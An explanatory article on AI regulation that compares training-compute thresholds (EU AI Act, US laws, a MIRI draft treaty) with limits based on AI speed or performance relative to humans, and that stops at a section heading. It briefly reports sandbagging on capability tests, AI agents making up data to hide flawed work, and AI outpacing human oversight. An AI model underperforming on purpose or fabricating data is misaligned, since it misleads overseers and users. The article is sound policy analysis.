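# Regulating AI by speed or performance relative to humans instead of training compute

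## Training compute as a legal threshold, and why some want another measure

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use training compute, the total amount of calculation that went into producing a model, to determine which systems they cover. When a model passes a stated amount, its maker takes on additional duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities.

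The alternative is to compare the finished system's performance with that of people. Such a rule could depend on how many times faster than a skilled person the system works, how good its results are next to human ones, or how much it speeds up AI research. None of the laws described below sets a limit as a multiple of human speed. The idea appears in proposals, and much of its appeal comes from things that training compute measures badly.

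### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the rate that chip makers quote. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Some proposals limit the rate, but laws on AI models base their thresholds on the total.

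*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed, and more in practice because chips run well below full speed.

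For a language model there is a short way to estimate the total. Such a model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and the text arrives in tokens, pieces of roughly a short word each. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter costs about two operations per token on the forward pass (one multiplication, one addition) and about four more on the backward pass, when the training program works out how to adjust it. That makes six. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accordingly gives the approximation

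C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of its worked cases is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. By the same formula, a dense model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

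A company can also estimate its training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%.

Calculating training compute is easier than deciding what to count, because developers train models in stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then refines it, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs, does not count as training. The Commission wants a cumulative total that includes post-training and the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, unless that data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100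 count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that developers fine-tune a model many times and that re-measuring it each time would be impractical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports no agreed standard, so one model can have several training totals, depending on whose rule applies. These differences mattered little while pre-training made up nearly all of the total.

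### Triggers in law

A legal threshold can be a trigger or a cap. A company that crosses a trigger takes on duties such as reporting or testing but may keep building. A cap forbids the activity above a set level. Existing AI laws use training compute as a trigger.

The main example is Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. That figure still stood in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The provider may argue at the same time that the model does not match the most advanced ones and should not be classified as posing systemic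 risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Providers of classified models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act judges "high impact" by comparison with the most advanced AI models, not with human ability.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the Act in 2026, did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

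The number of models estimated to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler found one model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported crossing it, plus a handful that outside estimates put above it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, gives a figure of about 30 models for 2025 in its *Summary* of a draft treaty. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

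The United States set a higher threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, report how they protected them, and share safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, but California and New York use the 10^26 threshold in their own laws. After its governor vetoed a first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, California enacted SB 53 in 2025. The law uses the threshold to define a frontier model and has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

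### MIRI's draft caps

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. That lower threshold is about a week of computing on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident.

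A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could try to stop people from improving them much.

MIRI's proposed treaty would cap training compute at a tenth of the level at which the EU starts requiring evaluations. The treaty would have outlawed the training of two models that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier in 2025: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Neither model reaches the EU's threshold, which therefore already seems to miss some strong models.

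Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the trained system can do, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The same problem affects any cap, including one that refers to human performance, because a ban on creating a system has to apply before the system exists and can be tested. A trigger can depend on a test of the finished system, since a regulator can ask for safeguards after the test and before release.

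The draft treaty does not rely on the compute cap alone. Better algorithms would let a developer do more with 10^24 FLOP every year, so the draft also restricts research into such algorithms. In an emergency, the treaty's technical director can change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the governing council must agree to the change.

### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the fullest defence of training compute. They think its most important property is that it tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue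 goals their makers did not intend. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these relationships is loose, and they describe compute as only a very crude proxy for risk.

Training compute has practical legal advantages that better proxies lack. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so companies plan them in detail and can estimate the compute before they begin. This allows a regulator to require precautions, such as protection against theft, while training is still under way. Outsiders can also check the figure, because the firm that rents out the chips can see how much they ran without seeing the developer's code or data. Finally, more compute costs more money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

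Capability tests do worse on nearly all of these counts. Evaluators cannot run them before a model is trained. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the score a lot, and failing a test does not prove that a model lacks the ability. A company might also choose easy tests or train a model to score below its real ability, which is called sandbagging. A model could even sandbag on its own. Compute is harder to fake, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model.

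Heim and Koessler therefore argue that compute should serve only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, which should then determine what safeguards each model needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks. The user threshold helps regulators decide which platforms to examine, and reaching it does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

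### How the link to capability weakens

Even a filter has to catch roughly the right models, and several developments have made that harder.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given result falls to about a sixth in two years. A result that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would have taken about 1.6 × 10^24 in August 2026. The estimate is based on models from 2023 and earlier, so the present rate could well be different, but even half that pace would matter for a fixed legal threshold.

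In principle, a regulator can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler point out that this keeps the threshold at the same level of capability but also covers more developers, including smaller ones with less money to comply, and gives regulators more work. They also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for progress in algorithms, but advise regulators against using it for now. The adjustment requires choosing a test on which to compare old and new methods, which raises most of the same problems as capability tests.

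Post-training is the more serious problem, because it changes the relation between compute and capability within a single model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined this in 2025 with policy writers at Google DeepMind. Their clearest example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had additional training in reasoning, meaning that it was taught to work through a problem at length before answering. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and expects that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and Epoch AI's view that o1 was built on GPT-4o is also a best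 guess.

A model's test scores can rise much faster than its training compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. After 8,000 steps it scored 71%. That stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so under a law that counts both stages together, the model's training compute would have grown by only about 20%.

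This evidence weakens part of the argument in Heim and Koessler's paper. In 2024 they could say that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and they judged it unlikely that post-training would let a model skip several generations of scaling. Partly for that reason, they left post-training compute out of the count. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast cannot last once reasoning training uses as much compute as pre-training. But if it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase is enough to reach that point, and from then on a rule that counted only pre-training would miss half of the total. The EU's rule avoids this problem by counting cumulative compute, but it still treats every operation as equal, regardless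 of how much it adds to the model's abilities.

Distillation opens a different gap. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" and inherits much of its ability with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the ratio may not carry over. If it did, a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP could produce a student trained with 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. The practice is common, and Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to train the smaller members of its Llama 4 family. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate non-public training data with a teacher, but they expressly exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They also exclude auxiliary reward models, which grade a model's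 answers during reinforcement learning and whose quality partly determines the result. The maker of a teacher above the threshold would have duties for that model once it was placed on the market, but a student below the threshold would be covered only if the Commission identified it on other grounds.

A model can also become more capable after training, with no increase in its training compute. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and a dense model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. Writing a hundred times as much therefore takes very roughly a hundred times the compute per question. Some of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from this longer working rather than from training. The software around a model matters as well. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude models to programming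 tools and makes them much more capable as coding assistants without further training.

Inference compute adds up across millions of users. The total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. For anyone worried about AI that outpaces people, this is perhaps the most important thing that a training compute threshold leaves out, because training compute is the same whether a model runs as one slow copy or a great many fast ones.

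### The objection from incentives

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that compute thresholds work against the economics of the AI industry. American banking law regulates banks differently according to the capital they hold, which creates some odd incentives, but banks generally still want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, already try to use less compute because it costs money, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do so. Small firms economise because they have to, and large ones because a slight gain in efficiency can save them millions of dollars. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth of the parameters.

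Ball argues that regulators then face two bad options. If they raise the threshold as the frontier advances, the law covers only the largest companies, which he believes already test their models seriously, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities below the threshold. If they leave the threshold where it is, it comes to cover much of the industry as chips get cheaper. The EU has so far left its threshold unchanged, and the rise from one reported model above it to an estimated thirty or so is what Ball would have predicted. The models just below 10^25 FLOP fit his claim that developers can reach the same abilities without crossing the threshold.

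The usual reply is that compute was only meant as a first filter. Heim and Koessler distinguish evasion from progress. A company that needs less compute because it found a better algorithm has not cheated, while one that just trains less with its existing algorithm gets a worse model. If the filter catches too many models, the burden is modest, at least in the EU, where a provider can present its case and leave the regime. Ball would accept reporting duties at frontier levels of compute, so the disagreement is narrower than his title suggests. Epoch AI takes a similar position. It expects the most capable models to remain among those trained with the most compute, and thinks compute can still show which models deserve scrutiny, provided that regulators review the measure and add other evidence.

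Using training compute as a first filter, with closer examination to follow, works well for models that the filter catches by mistake but rather badly for those it misses. Developers don't have to give the regulator an evaluation of a model below the threshold, so the examination meant to correct for a crude proxy never starts. The EU's remedy is to let the Commission designate such models, but the Commission must already have some reason to think a model is unusually capable. That reason has to come from how the system behaves, which is where gains from distillation, reasoning training and tools show up, regardless of how much compute was used in training.

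## What "ten times human" can mean

A law that forbade AI "more than ten times faster than a human" would have to define speed. In Critical Legal Thinking's *Speed Limit* (2025), Nathan Moore, a legal scholar at Birkbeck College, asks what the acceleration of AI is "indexed to and measured by" and answers that people generally mean speed of calculation. That definition would fail as a legal measure because a person needs several seconds to multiply two large numbers on paper, so every computer ever sold would break the limit, including those that run payrolls. Moore proposes no number, and he doubts that speed and intelligence are the same thing.

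Comparing people and machines on a task they both do is more useful. Even then, "ten times human" can refer to at least five things: how fast one copy of the system works, how much work all its copies do together, how good the results are, how long a task the system can manage, and how much it speeds up research.

To distinguish the meanings of "ten times human", suppose an expert needs 8 hours for a task, while an AI system's attempt takes 20 minutes and has a 50% chance of success. Let H be the expert's time, A the time for one AI attempt, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, and N the number of AI copies running.

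| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed multiple, per attempt | H ÷ A | 24 |
| Speed multiple, repeating failures | p × H ÷ A | 12 |
| Throughput in the expert's 8 hours | N × H ÷ A attempts | 24,000 attempts by 1,000 copies, about 12,000 of them successful |
| Performance multiple | AI output ÷ human output, with equal time or budget | Depends on the unit of output |
| Time horizon | Human task length at which p = 50% | 8 hours, but only if this task is typical of 8-hour tasks |
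| Progress multiplier | Pace of research with AI ÷ pace without it | Depends on the rest of the research |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", as EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* puts it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent. These three kinds correspond roughly to serial speed, throughput and quality, but none corresponds to time horizon or the progress multiplier.

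### The speed of one copy

Speed is the easiest of the five to put a number on. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought. The simulated brain does exactly what the original would have done, so the comparison doesn't need to account for quality.

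Existing AI systems don't work through a task as a person does, and they sometimes fail. In the example, dividing the person's 480 minutes by the system's 20 gives a speed multiple of 24, but only for attempts that succeed. If the system succeeds half the time, and someone recognises each failure and runs it again, a success takes two attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.5), or 40 minutes, and the multiple falls to 12.

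That calculation leaves out the time an expert often needs to check the AI's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built for OpenAI from real work in 44 occupations. The tasks took experts 7 hours on average, and comparing two finished pieces of work took another expert more than an hour. Suppose checking also takes an hour in the example. Each attempt then takes 80 minutes, two attempts take 160, and the multiple is 3. *GDPval* also considers experts who try a model a few times and do the work themselves if it keeps failing. With one try, the expected time in the example is 20 minutes for the attempt, 60 for the check and half of 480 for the expert's own work, a total of 320. The multiple is then 1.5, although the AI system is the same one that earlier had a multiple of 24.

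Retrying failed tasks also helps only if a second attempt has a fresh chance of success. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If "half the time" in the example meant that the system always solves half of such tasks and never solves the others, the speed multiple would be 24 for the tasks it solves and undefined for the others, however often the system was rerun.

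A high speed multiple can come from taking each step faster or from taking fewer steps. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would try things out, and they look things up less. The 24-fold speedup in the example might therefore come from taking a quarter as many steps, each six times as fast. Serial speed, the rate at which one copy works through a chain of steps, accounts for only the factor of six.

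Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI development, make the same distinction in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). They define a "superhuman coder" as a system that completes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time a company's best coder would take. It need not write or "think" 30 times as fast, so a rule that limited steps per second could fail to restrict such a system.

### Many copies at once

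A thousand copies of the example system make 24,000 attempts in the expert's 8 hours, and about 12,000 succeed. That is 12,000 times the throughput of one expert but only equal to that of a profession of 12,000 people, so anyone setting a throughput limit has to specify how many people the system is compared with. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the number of human researchers at the company. Their definition of a superhuman coder requires 30 times as many agents as researchers, running on 5% of the company's computing power. Together with the thirtyfold speed, this gives roughly 900 times the coding capacity of a human team of the company's size, even if every member were as fast as its top coder.

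More copies do little to speed up a single task that can't be divided. If all thousand copies work on it independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed on the first attempt, so the answer arrives after 20 minutes instead of an average of 40. That raises the speed multiple from 12 to 24, but even ten thousand copies would not raise it further. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, notes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit faster than one.

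Running more machines in parallel increases throughput, but it helps little with a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) overlooked this difference in a lecture on Bostrom's ideas, where he argued that speed has little to do with intelligence because engineers can always increase it with enough parallelism. METR makes the same distinction when it defines a long task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system can be a long task because each repair reveals the next problem.

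High throughput makes human checking especially difficult. The thousand copies also produce about 12,000 failures in a working day, mixed in with the successes. Checking all 24,000 results at an hour each would take 3,000 people a full working day.

### Why quality rarely has a multiple

"Ten times faster" has a clear meaning because time has a true zero and equal units. Scales like this are called ratio scales, and they also include length, weight and money. Celsius is not a ratio scale because its zero, the freezing point of water, is an arbitrary choice. This means 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the ratio changes if the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit, as 68 and 50.

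Most measures of quality are more like Celsius. If an AI system scores 90% on a test of 100 questions and a person scores 45%, the system has twice as many correct answers, but that doesn't make it twice as able. Adding 100 easy questions that both answer correctly would change the scores to 95% and 72.5%, a ratio of 1.3. On the original test, the person makes 5.5 times as many errors as the system. The ratio therefore depends on choices made by whoever writes the test, even when the test-takers are the same.

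Statistical models of ability do not solve the problem. Psychologists who design exams use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a simple version, where p is the chance of a correct answer,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If a system has ability 2 and a person has ability 1, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predictions, but it lowers the ratio of their abilities from 2 to 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.2. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) makes this explicit for its own model of AI performance, in which the difficulty scale can be shifted or stretched freely.

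Another limitation of direct comparison by experts is that it can't show that an AI is ten times better than people. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to compare AI work with human work without knowing which was which. The best of seven models in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the human expert or better in 47.6% of cases. This is a sensible test of whether a system has caught up with people, but the score stops at 100% whether the AI wins every comparison narrowly or by a huge margin.

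Some tasks produce results on a ratio scale. In one of METR's test tasks, the goal is to make a financial program run 30 times faster. If an expert achieved that in 8 hours and an AI system made the program 60 times faster in the same time, the performance multiple would be 2. Profits, defects per thousand parts and energy saved could be compared in the same way. But each multiple applies to only one kind of output, and making twice the profit doesn't necessarily take twice the skill.

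A more general approach is to compare gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland define artificial superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best human professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one, at every cognitive task. They measure these gaps on a logarithmic scale of the value of the work. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's, the system's would have to be worth sixteen times the best researcher's. This approach has the advantage that "twice the gap" makes sense even on a scale with an arbitrary zero. But someone still has to put a value on the work, and the two forecasters offer the definition for thinking about the future, not as a test.

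No such device helps with a task that no human can do, because there is no human time to divide by the AI's. Nobody could measure the ratio by having a person do the computation with a pencil, even if unlimited patience would make that possible in principle and the ratio would be in the millions or billions. Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence covers such tasks, so a rule based purely on ratios could not be applied in some of the cases that most worry its supporters.

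### How long a task the system can manage

Time horizon avoids the need to score quality by asking how long a person would take over the tasks that a system can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

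Here t is the human time for a task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. If the example system's horizon really is 8 hours and β is 0.86, it would succeed at about 86% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 1.6 hours, a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which is close to the gap that Kwa and colleagues found in practice.

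The formula does not include the time the AI takes, so the example system would have the same horizon if each attempt took 20 days. The figures 24, 12 and 24,000 are therefore not time horizons and cannot be used to calculate one. The 8 hours is a horizon only if the system succeeds half the time across tasks of that length, which one task cannot establish. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate.

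Time is a ratio scale, so an 80-hour horizon is ten times an 8-hour one. But that ratio compares two AI systems. "Ten times human" has no obvious meaning here, because horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans. Equal multiples also don't represent equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

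The idea behind the measure owes much to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who proposed in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a machine has artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI to sit exams and give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI to write large software applications or make scientific discoveries. Ngo extends the scale to groups, so that a (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t. He thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, 8 billion)-AGI.

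This is a more demanding standard than a time horizon. The example system, which has an even chance of success on one task, could fall far short of an 8-hour AGI, which has to beat most experts at most of what they can do in 8 hours. Both measures limit only the human's time. Ngo confirmed this in the discussion below his post, saying that his framework compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a bounded amount.

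A participant in that discussion objected that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but only the second requires building up new concepts. Ngo replied that a good summary also requires some of this, but accepted that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once. The objection is serious for a regulator because a threshold in hours would depend on the mix of tasks used to set it.

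### The pace of research

The progress multiplier measures progress across a whole field of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks of research without AI that would produce as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. They hold computing power roughly constant to exclude the effect of buying more chips.

Faster work on one part of research raises the multiplier by less than the speed multiple. Suppose that a researcher's 40-hour week includes two tasks like the one in the example, 16 hours in all, and that the other 24 hours go on waiting for experiments and discussing results. At a speed multiple of 12, the two tasks shrink to 80 minutes. The week's work now takes a little over 25 hours, so the progress multiplier is about 1.6. Instant completion of both tasks would bring it to only 1.7. In general,

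M = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ S)

where M is the multiplier, f the share of the time that AI speeds up and S the speed multiple for that share. Researchers might reorganise their work to use more of what has become cheap, and the formula leaves that out. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for some of it, yet they still estimate that a coder that made coding about 100 times faster would speed up AI research only about fivefold. They say that their forecast relies substantially on intuition.

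Forecasters can also measure acceleration against the past. METR (2025) asked about a period in which four months bring as much progress as a year did at the pace of 2018 to 2024. This threefold acceleration includes progress from larger spending on computing as well as from better algorithms, so a company could reach it by buying chips, without any help from AI.

### One system on both sides of the limit

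If a rule sets a limit of "ten times human" without specifying the measure, the example system breaks it when measured per attempt (24 times) or with failures repeated (12 times). The system complies if the comparison includes an hour of human checking (3 times) or if the rule refers to the pace of research (1.6 times).

A system can also be far above human level on one quantity and below it on another. If 100,000 copies of a system always succeeded at the expert's task but took 80 hours over it, each would work at a tenth of human speed, but together they would do the work of 10,000 experts. A cap on speed would not restrict any of them. By contrast, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that existing AI agents finished tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design 88.3% faster than human workers, a multiple of about 8.5 if that figure refers to time saved. Their work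 was worse, however, and they often made up data to hide its defects. Strictly speaking, those tasks have no speed multiple, because the definition requires equal quality.

A limit on one quantity may not hold back the others for long. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could build. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his argument that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. The argument concerns systems far more capable than the one in the example, but it counts against a permanent limit on speed alone.

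What lawmakers should limit depends on the harm they want to prevent. If they fear that AI will do work beyond human understanding, they need some measure of quality, even an awkward one. If they fear that people will lose the ability to supervise AI, the expert's 8 hours may be the wrong comparison. Moore's essay in Critical Legal Thinking is partly a plea to ask how the speed of machines relates to the time that people and institutions need. In the example, the relevant time would be the hour that a reviewer spends on each result, and even one copy produces three results in that hour.

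## Limits on how fast a system may run

Slowing an AI system down can help a reviewer who cannot keep up with it. Supporters of speed limits want AI to work slowly enough for people to notice and understand what it is doing, and to stop it if necessary.

### The case for slowing AI down

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will act many times faster than people.
2. People cannot supervise something that acts many times faster than they do.
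3. Some of these systems will do harm that people cannot undo once they notice it.
4. Slowing the systems down would give people enough time to step in.

Arguments about AI's speed advantage over humans usually start from hardware. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second and a neuron fires roughly a hundred times, so the transistor is about ten million times faster. At that ratio, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds. But a transistor does very little each time it switches. A large language model needs hundreds of billions of operations for every token it writes, and a whole system running at anything like the speed of its parts would produce far too much heat. Some proponents therefore assume only a hundredfold advantage and think the conclusion still holds.

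Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. To show how large a hundredfold speed advantage would be, Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, imagines the head of a company in which everyone else works 100 times faster than the boss. In one of the boss's working days, the staff would complete 100 days of work, or nearly five months' worth. If they sent the boss a question in the morning and got the answer that evening, they would have waited nearly five months, and they would probably stop asking. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic describes a milder version from a later essay by Aguirre in his newsletter, Import AI (2025). In that version, the boss runs at a fiftieth of the company's speed, so if the boss took a week off, almost a year would pass for the company.

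Aguirre expects competition to make the problem worse. A company or an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't, so people will hand over more and more decisions until their role amounts to clicking "yes, go ahead". He also blames complexity, citing a principle of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, roughly that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. Even a slow system could be too complicated for its human controllers, so a speed limit would remove only one of the reasons people might lose control.

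The claim about irreversible harm is easier to dispute, because fast thinking doesn't speed up the rest of the world. Cells in a laboratory dish still divide at their own pace. A faster controller doesn't make a drone fly faster, and moving the drone 100 times faster would take about 10,000 times the energy, since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A system that needs people's cooperation has to wait for them to reply and decide. A very fast system might spend most of its time waiting, which would give people a chance to find out what it was doing.

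The usual reply is that a fast system can use the waiting time. Between two sentences of a phone call, it could consider many possible answers and check facts online. It could talk to thousands of people at once, or set up companies and pay employees to do the physical work. Its competitors would also have a reason to remove slow human steps from their own operations.

A speed limit would not stop a system from talking to thousands of people at once, because many slow copies could do the same. The case for limiting speed is strongest when the harm happens entirely inside computers, such as when a system breaks into a network, because no physical step slows the attack.

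Extra time helps only if someone is watching and can understand what they see. Aguirre would apply the limit to the most powerful and general parts of a system and leave ordinary software alone. A database could answer as quickly as it does today, but the AI consulting it would not run dramatically faster than a person. He considers the limit crucial to keeping people meaningfully involved.

### Speed limits in existing law

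No law or published proposal appears to limit an AI system's running speed to a multiple of human speed. People who compare the speed of transistors with that of neurons do so to explain a danger, not to propose a legal limit. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a "speed limit" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to include in an international agreement, but that limit concerns how quickly AI automates its own development.

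Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, described in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023), required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of a self-propelled road vehicle. The vehicle could go no faster than the walker, so the limit was one times human speed. Anyone could see whether a driver was complying, because the person and the machine were doing the same thing on the same road. The rule also removed most of the benefit of a faster vehicle, and Parliament dropped it for light vehicles in 1896.

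Financial law defines one category of trading by machine speed. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. It classes a firm's trading as high-frequency if the firm uses equipment that minimises delay (such as computers placed beside the exchange's own), lets its system decide on orders without human intervention, and sends messages at a high rate, including new orders, changes and cancellations. A supplementary regulation sets the threshold at an average of two messages a second in any one financial instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, two a second comes to about 61,000 messages in a single share.

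A firm that meets this test needs authorisation, even if it trades only its own money, and must keep a time-ordered record of all its orders, including cancelled ones, for the regulator to inspect. It can still trade as fast as its equipment allows. The rule lets supervisors identify fast traders and review what they did, but it gives nobody extra time to intervene while they trade.

The message-rate threshold has no human baseline, so regulators never had to decide how fast a typical trader works. It measures throughput, so a program that reacts within a millionth of a second but sends one order a minute falls below the threshold. The rate is also easy to check, because every order passes through a trading venue that can record the time. An AI system's reasoning doesn't pass through a comparable checkpoint, so a regulator would have to count something else. Aguirre proposes counting the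 operations that chips perform.

### Aguirre's cap on operations per second

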